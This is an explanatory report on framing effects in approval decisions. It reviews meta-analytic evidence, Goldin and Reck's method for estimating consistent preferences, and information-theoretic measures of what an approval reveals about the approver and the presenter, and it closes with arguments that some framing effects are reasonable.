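The best evidence concerns risky-choice framing, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, as in the disease problem. Kühberger (1998) pooled more than 200 results from about 30,000 people, and Steiger and Kühberger (2018) updated the analysis and corrected it for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the disease problem in the Many Labs project, which counted every participating laboratory's results, so publication bias could not inflate the total. Im and Chen (2022)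 analysed how more than 100,000 people in 49 countries answered the same problem. Beyond risky choice, McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgements, with 49,564 participants.

Attribute framing describes one feature of a single thing in positive or negative terms, for example by giving a success rate or the matching failure rate. It resembles most approvals more closely, because an approver usually has one plan to accept or reject. Researchers have pooled less of the evidence on it. Dolgopolova and colleagues (2021) combined 76 results on how wording affects responses to food, and *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* compared several kinds of framing in 500 undergraduates.

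| Work | What people judged | Effect size (*d* unless stated) |
|---|---|---|
| Kühberger | Risky choices | 0.31 |
| Steiger and Kühberger | Risky choices, corrected for publication bias | 0.52 |
| Klein and colleagues | The disease problem | 0.60 |
| Im and Chen | The disease problem | 0.61 (Cohen's *h*, a similar measure for percentages) |
| McDonald | Moral judgements | 0.50 |
| *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* | Medical problems | 0.64 for attribute framing, 0.52 for risky choice |
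| Dolgopolova and colleagues | Food | 0.82 for attitudes, 0.05 for intentions |

The disease problem has replicated well, although with an effect of about 28 points, compared with the 50 that Tversky and Kahneman first reported. In 2022 DeKay and colleagues varied the subject, the size of the outcomes, the probabilities and the layout, and still found an average gap of about 26 points. But most of these experiments used the usual incomplete descriptions, so a tester who uses complete ones should expect a smaller gap.

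Attribute framing also seems to be real, but in the food results, wording strongly affected what people thought of a food and barely affected what they intended to do about it. Approval is a decision to let something happen, so a tester should ask people to accept or reject the plan, not just rate how good it sounds. The evidence is weakest for messages that stress either the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting, where pooled effects are typically around 0.10.

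In an experiment from *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, 58% of 316 people made the choice that their wording favoured. About half would have done so by chance, so 58% is not the share of people influenced by the wording. The wording gap was about 16 points, with a *d* of 0.34.

Expertise does little to protect people from the effect of wording. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients to imagine having lung cancer and choose a treatment. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% overall chose radiation under the survival wording and 44% under the mortality wording, and that the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients. LeBoeuf and Shafir list seven other studies in which experts were as susceptible as novices, and add that incentives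 did not reduce the effect either. The physicians in the cancer study were choosing for themselves in an imaginary case, so the size of the effect may be different when doctors approve treatment for real patients.

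## Estimating how many people would approve under either wording

The wording gap measures how far approval rates move, not how many people would approve whichever description they read. Asking everyone twice would measure that number directly, but people remember their first answer. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, the economists Goldin and Reck (2018) developed a way to estimate it when each person answers only once.

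Goldin and Reck give the example of an internet company that wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. Under an opt-in policy, the company can use the data only if the customer gives permission, while under an opt-out policy it can do so unless the customer objects. They suppose that 40% of customers allow access under opt-in and 65% under opt-out. The frame here is the default (what happens if the customer does nothing) rather than the wording, but the same arithmetic works for two descriptions of a plan.

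### The four assumptions

The method assumes four things about the people and the frames:

- Frame separability: the frame does not change what people prefer. Someone who picks hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and ice cream in summer has not shown a framing effect, because the season affects which of them is nicer to have.
- Frame exogeneity: the frame a person gets has nothing to do with how that person would answer. Random assignment guarantees this.
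- The consistency principle: people who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
- Frame monotonicity: if the frame changes people's choices, it pushes them all the same way. In the privacy example, nobody allows access under opt-in but refuses it under opt-out.

Goldin and Reck define a person's preference as whichever option better serves that person's own objectives, whether or not they choose it. They keep economists' usual assumption that people prefer whatever they choose, but only for people who choose consistently. They drop it for everyone else, because customers who switch with the default would have to prefer both options.

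### Deriving the two shares

A customer who allows access under opt-in has chosen against the frame, so by frame monotonicity they would also allow it under opt-out. The 40% who allow access under opt-in are therefore the customers who would allow it under either wording. Likewise, the 35% who refuse under opt-out are those who would refuse under either wording.

These two figures come from different groups of customers, but random assignment makes each group representative of all the customers, so an observer can add them. The sum is 75%, which is the share of customers who choose consistently. The other 25% follow the default. Of the consistent customers, 40 out of 75, or 53%, prefer to allow access.

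In general, let *Y*(1) be the approval rate under the frame that favours approval and *Y*(0) the rate under the other frame. The share of people who choose consistently is

*Y*(0) + 1 − *Y*(1),

which is 1 minus the wording gap. The share of these people who prefer to approve is

*Y*(0) ÷ [*Y*(0) + 1 − *Y*(1)].

The observer still can't sort every individual into a group, because a customer who refuses under opt-in might refuse under either wording or might just be following the default.

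### The disease problem

In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 72% of people chose the certain programme under the lives-saved wording and 22% chose it under the deaths wording. On these assumptions, that 22% would choose it under either wording, and the 28% who chose the gamble under the lives-saved wording would choose the gamble under either. The remaining 50%, who make up most of the 72%, would choose the certain programme only under the lives-saved wording. Among people whose choice doesn't depend on the wording, 44% (22 out of 50) prefer the certain programme.

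These estimates are rough, because only about 150 people read each wording. The formulas in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) imply a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60% for the share of people who choose consistently. Among these people, the interval for the share who prefer the certain programme is about 34% to 54%, so the data don't show whether most of them prefer the gamble. The margin of error grows as the number of consistent people shrinks.

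The assumptions are also doubtful here. Frame separability may fail for readers who took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, because for them the two wordings described different programmes.

Frame monotonicity probably fails too. When LeBoeuf and Shafir gave students both versions, 7% switched in the unexpected direction, choosing the gamble under the lives-saved wording and the certain programme under the deaths wording. Suppose 7% of Tversky and Kahneman's students would have done the same. That 7% would be part of both the 22% who chose the certain programme under the deaths wording and the 28% who chose the gamble under the lives-saved wording. Subtracting it from each leaves 15% who would choose the certain programme under both wordings and 21% who would choose it under neither, so the consistent share falls from 50% to 36%.

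The method also assumes that each person's answer to each frame is fixed. If every customer instead decided partly by chance, allowing access 40% of the time under opt-in and 65% under opt-out, the company would observe the same two approval rates, and the formula would again put the consistent share at 75%. But if each customer answered once under each policy, only 47% would give the same answer both times. A tester who suspects this much noise needs a retest control before calling anyone consistent.

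### If the frame pushes people in different directions

When each person answers only once, an observer can't confirm that a frame pushes everyone the same way, but can sometimes rule this out by finding a subgroup whose approval rate moves in the opposite direction from the rest. For example, if nurses approve the hospital's records plan more often after reading the unfavourable description, and technicians approve it less often, frame monotonicity is false.

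Even then, the formula for consistent people's preferences gives some information. Random assignment splits the people who choose against each frame's push equally between the two groups. The method therefore wrongly counts half of them as always approving and half as never approving, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. So in the privacy example, at least 53% of consistent customers prefer to allow access, and in the disease problem, at most 44% of consistent people prefer the certain programme.

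The preferences of the whole population are harder to estimate, because nobody has observed what the people who follow the frame prefer. If the frame pushes everyone the same way, the share who prefer to approve must lie between the two approval rates. In the privacy example, 40% always allow access, so the share is 40% if none of those who follow the default prefer to allow it and 65% if all of them do. For the certain programme in the disease problem, the range is 22% to 72%.

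Without frame monotonicity, the lower bound falls to *Y*(0) − [1 − *Y*(1)], or to zero if that is negative. The upper bound rises to *Y*(0) + *Y*(1), or to 100% if the sum is larger. The range becomes 5% to 100% in the privacy example and 0% to 94% in the disease problem. The 5% is the case in which all of the 35% who refuse under opt-out would have allowed access under opt-in. They would then account for 35 of the 40% who allow access under opt-in, leaving 5% who would allow it under either wording.

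Under these wider bounds, a majority can choose one option under each frame even though a majority prefers the other. This could happen at Hospital B in the earlier example, where 60 of 100 people approve the records plan under each wording. The formula implies that everyone is consistent and 60% prefer the plan, but 30 people actually switch. If all 30 would be better off by their own standards without the plan, they and the 25 who always reject it make a majority of 55 against it. Frame monotonicity rules this out, because it implies that everyone who approves under the unfavourable wording prefers the plan.

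Some psychologists doubt that people who follow the frame have any preference to discover. On that view, an observer needs only the estimate for consistent people. Goldin and Reck point out that randomising the wording of a referendum would not give the same result as counting only consistent voters. Suppose half the voters are consistent, and 70% of these support a proposal. If the other half follow the wording, and each wording goes to half of all voters, the proposal gets 35% of the vote from consistent supporters and 25% from people following the favourable wording. The total of 60% would fall short of a two-thirds requirement, which the 70% support among consistent voters would meet.

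### Why consistent people may differ from the rest

Goldin and Reck describe two reasons why people who follow the frame often have different preferences from everyone else. One is that personal characteristics may affect both whether people choose consistently and what they prefer. For example, highly educated customers might be less affected by defaults and also less willing to share their data.

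The other reason is that people may take more care when more is at stake for them. Suppose the nurses on duty that Sunday strongly oppose the hospital's plan because they would have to work 6 hours without records, while other staff mildly support it because the new system is slightly more convenient. The nurses would reject the plan under either description, but many of the mild supporters might change their answer with the wording. The staff who give the same answer under both descriptions would then be more opposed to the plan than the staff as a whole.

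Goldin and Reck studied this problem with records from a large health care and insurance firm. New employees had to opt in to the firm's pension plan until April 1998, when the firm began enrolling them unless they opted out. The firm did not randomise the policy, but the people it hired before and after the change were similar in pay, age, sex and race.

Under opt-in, 49.1% of employees enrolled, compared with 85.9% under opt-out. By Goldin and Reck's method, 49.1% would always enrol, 14.1% never would, and 36.8% follow the default. So 63.2% would make the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of these consistent employees prefer to enrol. Enrolment was higher under opt-out in every subgroup Goldin and Reck examined, as frame monotonicity predicts.

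The consistent employees did not appear representative of all employees. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely than the lower earners to prefer enrolment. Goldin and Reck therefore estimated the preferences of the inconsistent employees under several assumptions.

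| Assumption | Employees who follow the default and prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| The default may push people either way | 0–100% of inconsistent employees | 35.0–100% |
| The default pushes everyone the same way (also assumed in all rows below) | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| Followers prefer enrolment no more often than consistent employees | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
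| Followers have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Followers have the same preferences as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Among similar employees, only the stakes determine who follows the default | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The estimates for all employees in the last three rows are fairly close, between 69% and 78%, but they depend on assumptions about people whose choices reveal little about their preferences. Without those assumptions, the data show only that at least about half of employees prefer to enrol, and even this requires assuming frame monotonicity.

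A tester can learn more about the people who follow a frame by making them less susceptible to it without changing what they prefer, for example by giving them more time to decide. Goldin and Reck extend the privacy example this way. Suppose such a change raises the share who allow access under opt-in from 40% to 45% and lowers the share under opt-out from 65% to 50%. The share who choose consistently then rises from 75% to 95%. Of the 20 percentage points of newly consistent customers, 5 allow access under both policies. So 25% of the newly consistent customers prefer to allow access, compared with 53% of those who were already consistent.

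This works only if the change makes people less susceptible to the wording, so LeBoeuf and Shafir's results count against simply asking people for their reasons.

### Biases that act under every frame

Suppose the hospital's chief executive signs both descriptions of the records plan, and some staff approve because they are afraid to refuse. They would approve under either wording, so the method counts them as consistent people who prefer the plan. The consistency principle is false in their case, but the tester couldn't tell this from the two approval rates. The tester would have to remove the signature from some copies to find out whether it matters.

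Goldin and Reck give an example in which people choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, and either can be the default. Some people follow the default. Others ignore it but give too much weight to having money immediately. If people in this second group take the smaller payment under both defaults, a tester using the method would conclude that they prefer it, even if waiting would serve their objectives better. The tester could detect this bias by also offering the choice well in advance, when neither payment is immediate.

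The same bias might explain some of the pension results. Most consistent employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000 chose not to enrol, perhaps because they gave too much weight to their current pay. Goldin and Reck found another plausible explanation. Employees had to stay for two years to keep the employer's contributions, and the groups most likely to leave before then were also the least likely to prefer enrolment. This suggests that many of them had a good reason not to enrol, although it doesn't rule out the bias.

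If an observer estimates that 45% of staff would approve a plan under both wordings, this implies only that switching between those wordings would not change these people's answers. They may still approve because of a mistake or pressure common to both versions.

### Setting conflicting choices aside

A more cautious approach is to draw conclusions about a person's welfare only from choices that don't conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) say that a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if he or she never chooses *y* when *x* is available, in any frame the observer considers relevant. If a board member approves the records plan under the favourable description and rejects it under the unfavourable one, neither choice is unambiguous. Bernheim and Rangel would accept this ambiguity because they want a standard that never overrules what people choose.

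In the disease problem, an observer who knew everyone's answers to both wordings could apply this standard to each person, but would reach no conclusion about those who switched. If each person answers only once, the observer doesn't know whose choices conflict. Goldin and Reck also object that the approach gives no information about the people affected by the frame. Their own method can at least bound what the whole population prefers, but it requires stronger assumptions.

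Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. They imagine someone who chooses *x* after hearing a description, and *y* when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice of *x* is the better guide. Similarly, if a board member approved the records plan mistakenly believing that the hospital could return to the old system on day 40, an observer could discard the approval and keep the member's rejection of the plan under a description he or she understood.

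Bernheim and Rangel argue that when people who switched say which of their answers they stand by, they are just making one more choice, under another set of conditions. An observer who lets that choice override the earlier answers needs a reason to trust it more, and asking people which choice to trust would raise the same problem.

### When more frames do not help

*Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) showed that whether an observer can work out what people prefer by testing enough frames depends on how those people make decisions. In its model, the observer already knows how a person decides and infers the person's preference from their choices under different frames.

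The University of Zurich's *Nudging Does Not Necessarily Improve Decisions* illustrates the result with a diner who orders the first acceptable dish on the menu and finds both salad and steak acceptable. The diner orders whichever is listed first. Someone who would enjoy the steak more behaves exactly like someone who would enjoy the salad more, so no reordering of the menu can show which dish the diner would enjoy more.

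Other ways of deciding do leave evidence. Benkert and Netzer imagine a shopper whose online search returns four products, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, two on each page. The shopper buys the best available product on the first page, and turns to the second only if everything on the first is out of stock. If *a* and *b* are on the first page, an observer who watches enough purchases might learn that the shopper prefers *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*. If *b* and *d* then swap places, the observer might also learn that the shopper prefers *a* to *d* and *c* to *b*. The best two products must then be *a* and *c*, although the observer still doesn't know which the shopper likes more.

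Like the diner, people who always take the default would make the same choices whatever they preferred. If half the people in the disease problem similarly choose whichever programme the wording favours, testing more wordings that affect them the same way would not narrow the range of 22% to 72%.

Response times might narrow the estimate. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) shows how to use them, under certain assumptions about how frames distort choices. Someone who is truly indifferent would choose whichever option each frame favours, and would do so equally fast under both frames. By combining response times with choices, an observer can work out where the share who would approve without the distortion lies between the two approval rates.

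## Calculating what an approval reveals about the approver and the presenter

Under Goldin and Reck's assumptions, 22% of Tversky and Kahneman's students would always choose the certain programme, 28% would always choose the gamble, and 50% would follow the wording. These percentages describe a group, but an observer usually sees one answer at a time and wants to know what it reveals about the person who gave it. The answer may also reveal something about the presenter, and information theory measures both kinds of information in bits.

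### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty about something that has several possible outcomes. Learning that an outcome of probability *p* has happened provides log₂(1/*p*) bits, so rare outcomes provide more than common ones. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing either way, and each result provides log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads provides 0.15 bits and tails provides 3.32. The entropy is the average of these figures, weighted by how often each happens:

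*H* = 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits.

A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero, because nobody learns anything from tossing it.

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin under a cup and reports how it landed, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the report, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards the chances are 90% and 10%, which leaves 0.47 bits, so the report carries 0.53 bits about the coin. A friend who reports heads every time, without looking, provides none. In general,

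*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*),

where *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average entropy of *X* that remains once *Y* is known. The measure is symmetric: *X* reveals exactly as much about *Y* as *Y* reveals about *X*. This is convenient here, because experiments report how answers vary with the wording, and an observer wants to work backwards from the answer.

### What an answer can depend on

Whether someone approves can depend on the plan, on the frame, and on what type of approver they are (someone who always approves, for example, or someone who follows the wording). Each dependence has its own formula:

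- *I*(answer; plan) = *H*(answer) − *H*(answer | plan)
- *I*(answer; frame) = *H*(answer) − *H*(answer | frame)
- *I*(answer; type) = *H*(answer) − *H*(answer | type)

If the observer already knows which wording the approver read, the last formula becomes

*I*(answer; type | frame) = *H*(answer | frame) − *H*(answer | type and frame).

None of these quantities can exceed the entropy of the answer, which is at most 1 bit when the only answers are yes and no.

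Engineers have used the same tools to measure how much a person contributes to a decision. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) took the entropy that remains in a system's action once the automation's outputs are known and divided it by the action's total entropy. The ratio is zero if the automation fully determines the action, even when a person formally gives the order, and one if the action is independent of the automation.

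### The disease problem in bits

The figures in bits below are new calculations from the percentages Tversky and Kahneman reported. Suppose 100 people divide into types as Goldin and Reck's method implies, and half of each type read each wording.

| Type of approver | Reads the lives-saved wording | Reads the deaths wording |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the certain programme | 11 choose the certain programme | 11 choose the certain programme |
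| Always chooses the gamble | 14 choose the gamble | 14 choose the gamble |
| Follows the wording | 25 choose the certain programme | 25 choose the gamble |

In total, 47 people choose the certain programme. Of these, 36 read about lives saved, so learning that someone chose it raises the probability that they read that wording from 50% to 77%. Twenty-five of the 47 (53%) would have chosen the gamble if they had read about deaths.

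To get the information about the frame, start with the entropy of the choice. With 47% choosing one programme and 53% the other, it is 0.997 bits. Among people who read about lives saved, the split is 72% to 28%, with an entropy of 0.855 bits. Among those who read about deaths it is 22% to 78%, with an entropy of 0.760 bits. The average of the two is 0.808, so

*I*(choice; frame) = 0.997 − 0.808 = 0.19 bits.

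If the observer knew each person's type instead, there would be no uncertainty about the choices of the consistent half. The other half would choose either programme with equal probability, depending on which wording they happened to get, so their choices would have an entropy of 1 bit. The average is 0.50 bits, and

*I*(choice; type) = 0.997 − 0.50 = 0.50 bits.

An observer who knows both the type and the frame can predict the choice exactly. So if the frame is known, all of the remaining uncertainty about the choice comes from the type, and

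*I*(choice; type | frame) = 0.808 − 0 = 0.81 bits.

The 0.19 bits is the most secure of these results because, apart from sampling error, it depends only on the approval rates and random assignment. The other two figures also depend on how people divide into types. If 7% of people switch in the unexpected direction, as in LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment, the choice carries only 0.36 bits about the type when the frame is unknown, but still carries 0.81 when the frame is known. If everyone were alike, and chose the certain programme by chance 72% of the time under one wording and 22% under the other, the choice would still carry 0.19 bits about the frame but none about the person who made it.

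Douer and Meyer's ratio has the same weakness. In the disease problem, with the frame in place of the automation, the ratio is 0.808 ÷ 0.997, or 81%. But it would also be 81% if people chose by chance, because it counts everything the frame doesn't explain as the person's contribution. Douer and Meyer avoid this by assuming in their model that the system has no internal noise. An observer of approvals can't assume that, and needs a retest control to measure how much of the remaining uncertainty is noise.

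### Why the wording should be on record

An observer who sees the choice but not the wording learns 0.50 bits about the approver's type. Also seeing the wording raises this to 0.81 bits, with no further questions to the approver.

Most of the benefit of knowing the wording comes from people who choose against the frame. On these assumptions, anyone who picks the certain programme after reading about deaths would pick it under either wording. The same is true of only 31% of those who pick it after reading about lives saved (22 out of 72). An observer who doesn't know which wording was used has to combine the two cases, and can say only that the chance is 47%.

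A hospital that files only "the board approved" throws away evidence. If it also files the description the board was given, an auditor can give more weight to a yes that the board gave to an unfavourable description. The auditor also needs to know roughly how many people that wording sways, which can be estimated from a test on similar approvers.

### When approvals reveal more about the presenter

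Measured in bits, a choice in the disease problem reveals more about the approver than about the presenter, despite the large framing effect. It carries 0.50 bits about the approver and 0.19 bits about the frame, which the presenter controls. The balance depends on how many people follow the wording.

To find the point at which an approval reveals more about the presenter than about the approver, let *s* be the share of approvers who follow the frame. Suppose the rest are split evenly between those who always approve and those who always refuse, and that each wording is equally likely.

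1. Half of all answers are approvals, so the entropy of the answer is 1 bit.
2. If the type is known, only the followers' answers are uncertain, with an entropy of 1 bit each. The average remaining entropy is *s*, and the answer carries 1 − *s* bits about the type.
3. Under the favourable wording, the followers and half of the others approve, for an approval rate of (1 + *s*)/2. Under the unfavourable wording the rate is (1 − *s*)/2. Let *h*(*p*) be the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability *p* of yes. Both rates give the same entropy, so the answer carries 1 − *h*((1 + *s*)/2) bits about the frame.
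4. The answer carries more about the frame than about the type when *h*((1 + *s*)/2) is less than *s*.

At *s* = 0.65, the left-hand side is 0.669, which is still too large. At *s* = 0.66, it is 0.658, which is just small enough, so the threshold is about 0.659, or roughly two thirds.

| Share who follow the frame | Bits about the frame | Bits about the type, frame unknown | Bits about the type, frame known |
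|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 66% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

There are sensible measures other than bits. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measures a signal's value by how much it could improve a decision over the best one someone could make without it. Mutual information is a special case of this measure, and signals can rank differently for other decisions.

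Suppose the observer of the disease problem has to guess each person's type. Without seeing any choices, the observer does best by guessing that everyone follows the wording, which is right 50% of the time. Seeing the choice raises this only to 53%. If the observer instead has to guess which wording the person read, seeing the choice raises the success rate from 50% to 75%. Measured by correct guesses, the choice reveals far more about the presenter's wording than about the approver.

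The two measures disagree because a choice always rules out one type. For example, someone who chose the certain programme can't be a person who always gambles. This is a large gain in bits, but the two remaining types are almost equally likely, so it barely improves guesses. An observer who also knows the wording guesses the type correctly 75% of the time, so recording the wording helps on both measures.

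### Why invariance is not enough

A hospital administrator who approves every plan would pass any test of invariance, because the wording gap and the flip rate would both be zero. But the entropy of the administrator's answers would also be zero. Mutual information can't exceed that entropy, so an approval would carry no information about the plan, the frame or anything else.

Besides giving approvers the same plan in different words, the tester therefore has to give them plans that differ in substance and check that the approval rates differ too. This second check tests for discrimination, which Tversky and Kahneman's data can't measure because everyone considered the same two programmes.

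Software researchers already pair invariance tests, in which a change to the input should not change a language program's output, with directional expectation tests, in which the output should change in a particular way (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2020). For the hospital's records plan, a directional test could use a second plan that is identical except that the hospital can never return to the old system. The tester can expect less support for this second plan without knowing whether the board should approve the original.

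In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the same argument about language models that grade text. They compared a grader tested only for invariance to a thermometer welded to one reading. They also proved that a grader can have any combination of invariance and sensitivity to substance, so a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. In their experiment, seven models judged whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. When the verdict threshold was set to make the models highly invariant, their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of edits that changed only the style, but changed after only 31.9% of edits that altered how much the claim asserted.

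The table shows how four approvers could combine the two properties. Half the plans they see are safe and half are harmful, and each wording is equally likely.

| | Approves safe plans much more often than harmful ones | Approves safe and harmful plans equally often |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording makes no difference** | A careful reviewer approves 90% of safe plans and 10% of harmful ones under either wording. Each answer carries 0.53 bits about the plan and none about the wording. | An administrator approves everything. Each answer carries no information. |
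| **Wording makes a large difference** | A reviewer approves 84% of safe plans and 50% of harmful ones under the favourable wording, but 50% and 16% under the unfavourable one. Each answer carries 0.09 bits about the plan and 0.09 about the wording. | A reviewer approves 90% of plans with a favourable description and 10% of the rest. Each answer carries 0.53 bits about the wording and none about the plan. |

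The swayed reviewer in the bottom-left cell distinguishes safe plans from harmful ones equally well under both wordings. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from their readiness to say yes. The function *Z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The ability is *Z*(safe plans approved) − *Z*(harmful plans approved), which is about 1 under both wordings. The threshold for saying yes is −½ times the sum of the same two terms. It moves from about −0.5 under the favourable wording to +0.5 under the unfavourable one, so the reviewer demands less evidence when the description is favourable.

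Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind when 290 people judged whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. People who saw recommendations from an AI system, which was right 70% of the time, had a lower threshold for saying that the theme was present than people without help. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in their ability to distinguish sets with the theme from sets without it. Knowledge of the task predicted this ability but not the threshold. A recommendation adds information, so this wasn't a framing effect, but it illustrates why a tester should look at the threshold as well as the number of correct decisions.

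The tester should report invariance and discrimination separately because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a simple average of the two gives the same score to a grader that never changes its verdict and one that changes it after every edit. Mutual information doesn't show whether a reviewer favors safe or harmful plans. A reviewer who approved 10% of safe plans and 90% of harmful ones would provide the same 0.53 bits about the plan as the careful reviewer, so the tester also has to check which plans get the higher approval rate.

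Someone must decide which differences between plans are substantive. Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide, because using a language model would have meant testing models against a model's opinion. Letting the presenter decide which plans are worse would be a similar mistake when testing approvals.

### Presenters who choose the wording on purpose

All the figures for the disease problem assume that each reader is randomly assigned a wording, with each wording equally likely. A presenter who wants approval has no reason to choose the wording at random. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, modelled a sender who uses framing to shift what a receiver believes before giving any evidence. They proved that choosing among frames at random never gives the sender a better expected result than using the best single frame.

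Suppose a presenter who favours the certain programme always describes it in terms of lives saved. Of 100 people, 72 choose it, and 50 of those 72 (69%) would have chosen the gamble under the other wording. That share is 53% when the wording is random. An observer who wrongly believes the wording was random will think that 47% of those who chose the certain programme would do so under either wording, when the true figure is 31%.

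If the observer knows the presenter's habit, the choice reveals nothing new about the frame. It carries 0.86 bits about the type on average, slightly more than the 0.81 bits available when the wording is random and on record, but the two answers differ greatly in how much they reveal. The presenter's habit makes a refusal stronger evidence, because a person who chooses the gamble despite the wording reveals their type completely. It makes an approval weaker evidence, because a person who chooses the certain programme probably just followed the wording.

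A presenter who knows how each approver responds to the wordings can change the number of approvals even when the wording gap is zero. At Hospital B in the earlier example, the gap was zero because 15 of 100 people approved the records plan only under the favourable wording and 15 others only under the unfavourable one. A presenter could raise the number of approvals from 60 to 75 by giving each person the wording they would approve, and an opponent of the plan could lower it to 45 by doing the reverse. The flip rate is a better warning of this than the wording gap.

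Small effects can also have large consequences. Dütting and colleagues give an example in which a prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. (Their text swaps guilty and innocent, but the figures work only this way round.) The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the judge initially believes that 33% of defendants are guilty, a recommendation to convict raises the probability of guilt to just under 50%, so the judge always acquits. If the prosecutor's style of argument raises the initial belief to one third, the probability reaches exactly 50%. The judge then follows every recommendation to convict, and the conviction rate rises from zero to about 66%. The verdicts now carry about 0.25 bits of information about guilt, but all of it comes from the prosecutor's recommendations, which an observer could have read directly.

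The most serious problem arises when the presenter knows which plans are harmful and words them accordingly. In Dütting and colleagues' model, the sender picks the frame before learning the facts, because a frame that varied with the facts would work just like any other signal. Real presenters often know the plan first. Suppose approvers respond like this:

| | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording |
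|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 80% approve | 60% approve |
| Harmful plan | 60% approve | 40% approve |

When both are described in the same way, whether favourably or unfavourably, safe plans get 20 points more support than harmful ones. If the presenter describes harmful plans favourably and safe plans unfavourably, both get 60% support, and approval carries no information about whether the plan is safe.

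The opposite error is also possible. Suppose approvers can't tell safe plans from harmful ones, and approve 72% of plans with a favourable description and 22% of the rest. If the two kinds of plan were equally common and a presenter used the favourable wording only for harmful ones, the approvals would carry 0.19 bits about whether a plan is harmful, and 77% of the approved plans would be harmful. An auditor who found this correlation might think that the approvers had detected harmfulness and preferred it. A tester can tell how much the approvers themselves discriminate only by assigning the wordings independently of the plans.

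## When changing one's answer with the wording is reasonable

Some presenters describe the plans they believe in by their strengths and the plans they doubt by their weaknesses. An approver who has noticed this habit has a reason to answer differently when the wording changes. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that many framing effects are reasonable, either because the wording is a clue of this kind or because the person has no settled preference between the options. They trace the usual case against framing effects to two assumptions:

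1. A person's preferences are complete. For any two options, the person prefers the first, prefers the second, or values them exactly equally. Exact ties are rare, so one of the available options is almost always the best for that person.
2. The wording carries no information that matters to the choice, so the same option is best under both wordings.
3. Someone who chooses differently under the two wordings has therefore failed to choose the best option at least once.

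McKenzie and colleagues accept that the conclusion follows from the two assumptions if preferences aren't circular, but they deny that the assumptions always hold. If either one fails, a person can switch answers without having made a bad choice.

### Clues in the choice of words

Two descriptions are information-equivalent if they are logically equivalent and support the same inferences about anything relevant to the listener's decision. Speakers rarely choose at random between logically equivalent wordings, so the one they pick can reveal something that neither wording states. Psychologists call this information leakage.

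Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, express the idea in terms of probability. Let *C* be a fact that matters to the listener, and let "A" and "B" be two equivalent wordings. Suppose speakers are more likely to say "A" when *C* is true than when it is false:

*P*("A" | *C*) > *P*("A" | not *C*).

Bayes's theorem then implies that *C* is more probable after the listener hears "A" than after the listener hears "B":

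*P*(*C* | "A") > *P*(*C* | "B").

In one experiment, people rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, while others had a die with five black sides and one white side. The dice were secretly weighted so that either kind could produce the same result. When three of the six rolls came up black, 83% of people with one black side described the result by its black rolls, compared with 36% of people with five. A listener who starts out thinking the two dice are equally likely should therefore raise the probability that the die had one black side from 50% to 70% after hearing about the black rolls, or lower it to 21% after hearing about the white rolls.

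McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found a similar pattern with cups of water in 2003. Speakers were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had previously been full, and listeners who heard "half empty" were more likely to infer that it had been. Listeners also inferred more from "half empty" than from "half full". This makes sense because people usually describe a cup by how full it is, so "half empty" is a stronger clue. In a medical version, listeners were more likely to think an old treatment had saved fewer patients when the new treatment's results were given as 50% survival rather than 50% mortality.

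People filling in a questionnaire might guess what the researchers want, so in a 2006 study Sher and McKenzie watched what people did with real cups. They gave each person a full cup and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one into the other and then set out "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup". Both cups then held the same amount, but people who heard "half-empty" were more likely to set out the cup that had started full. Follow-up questionnaires showed that participants had not worked out the purpose of the experiment.

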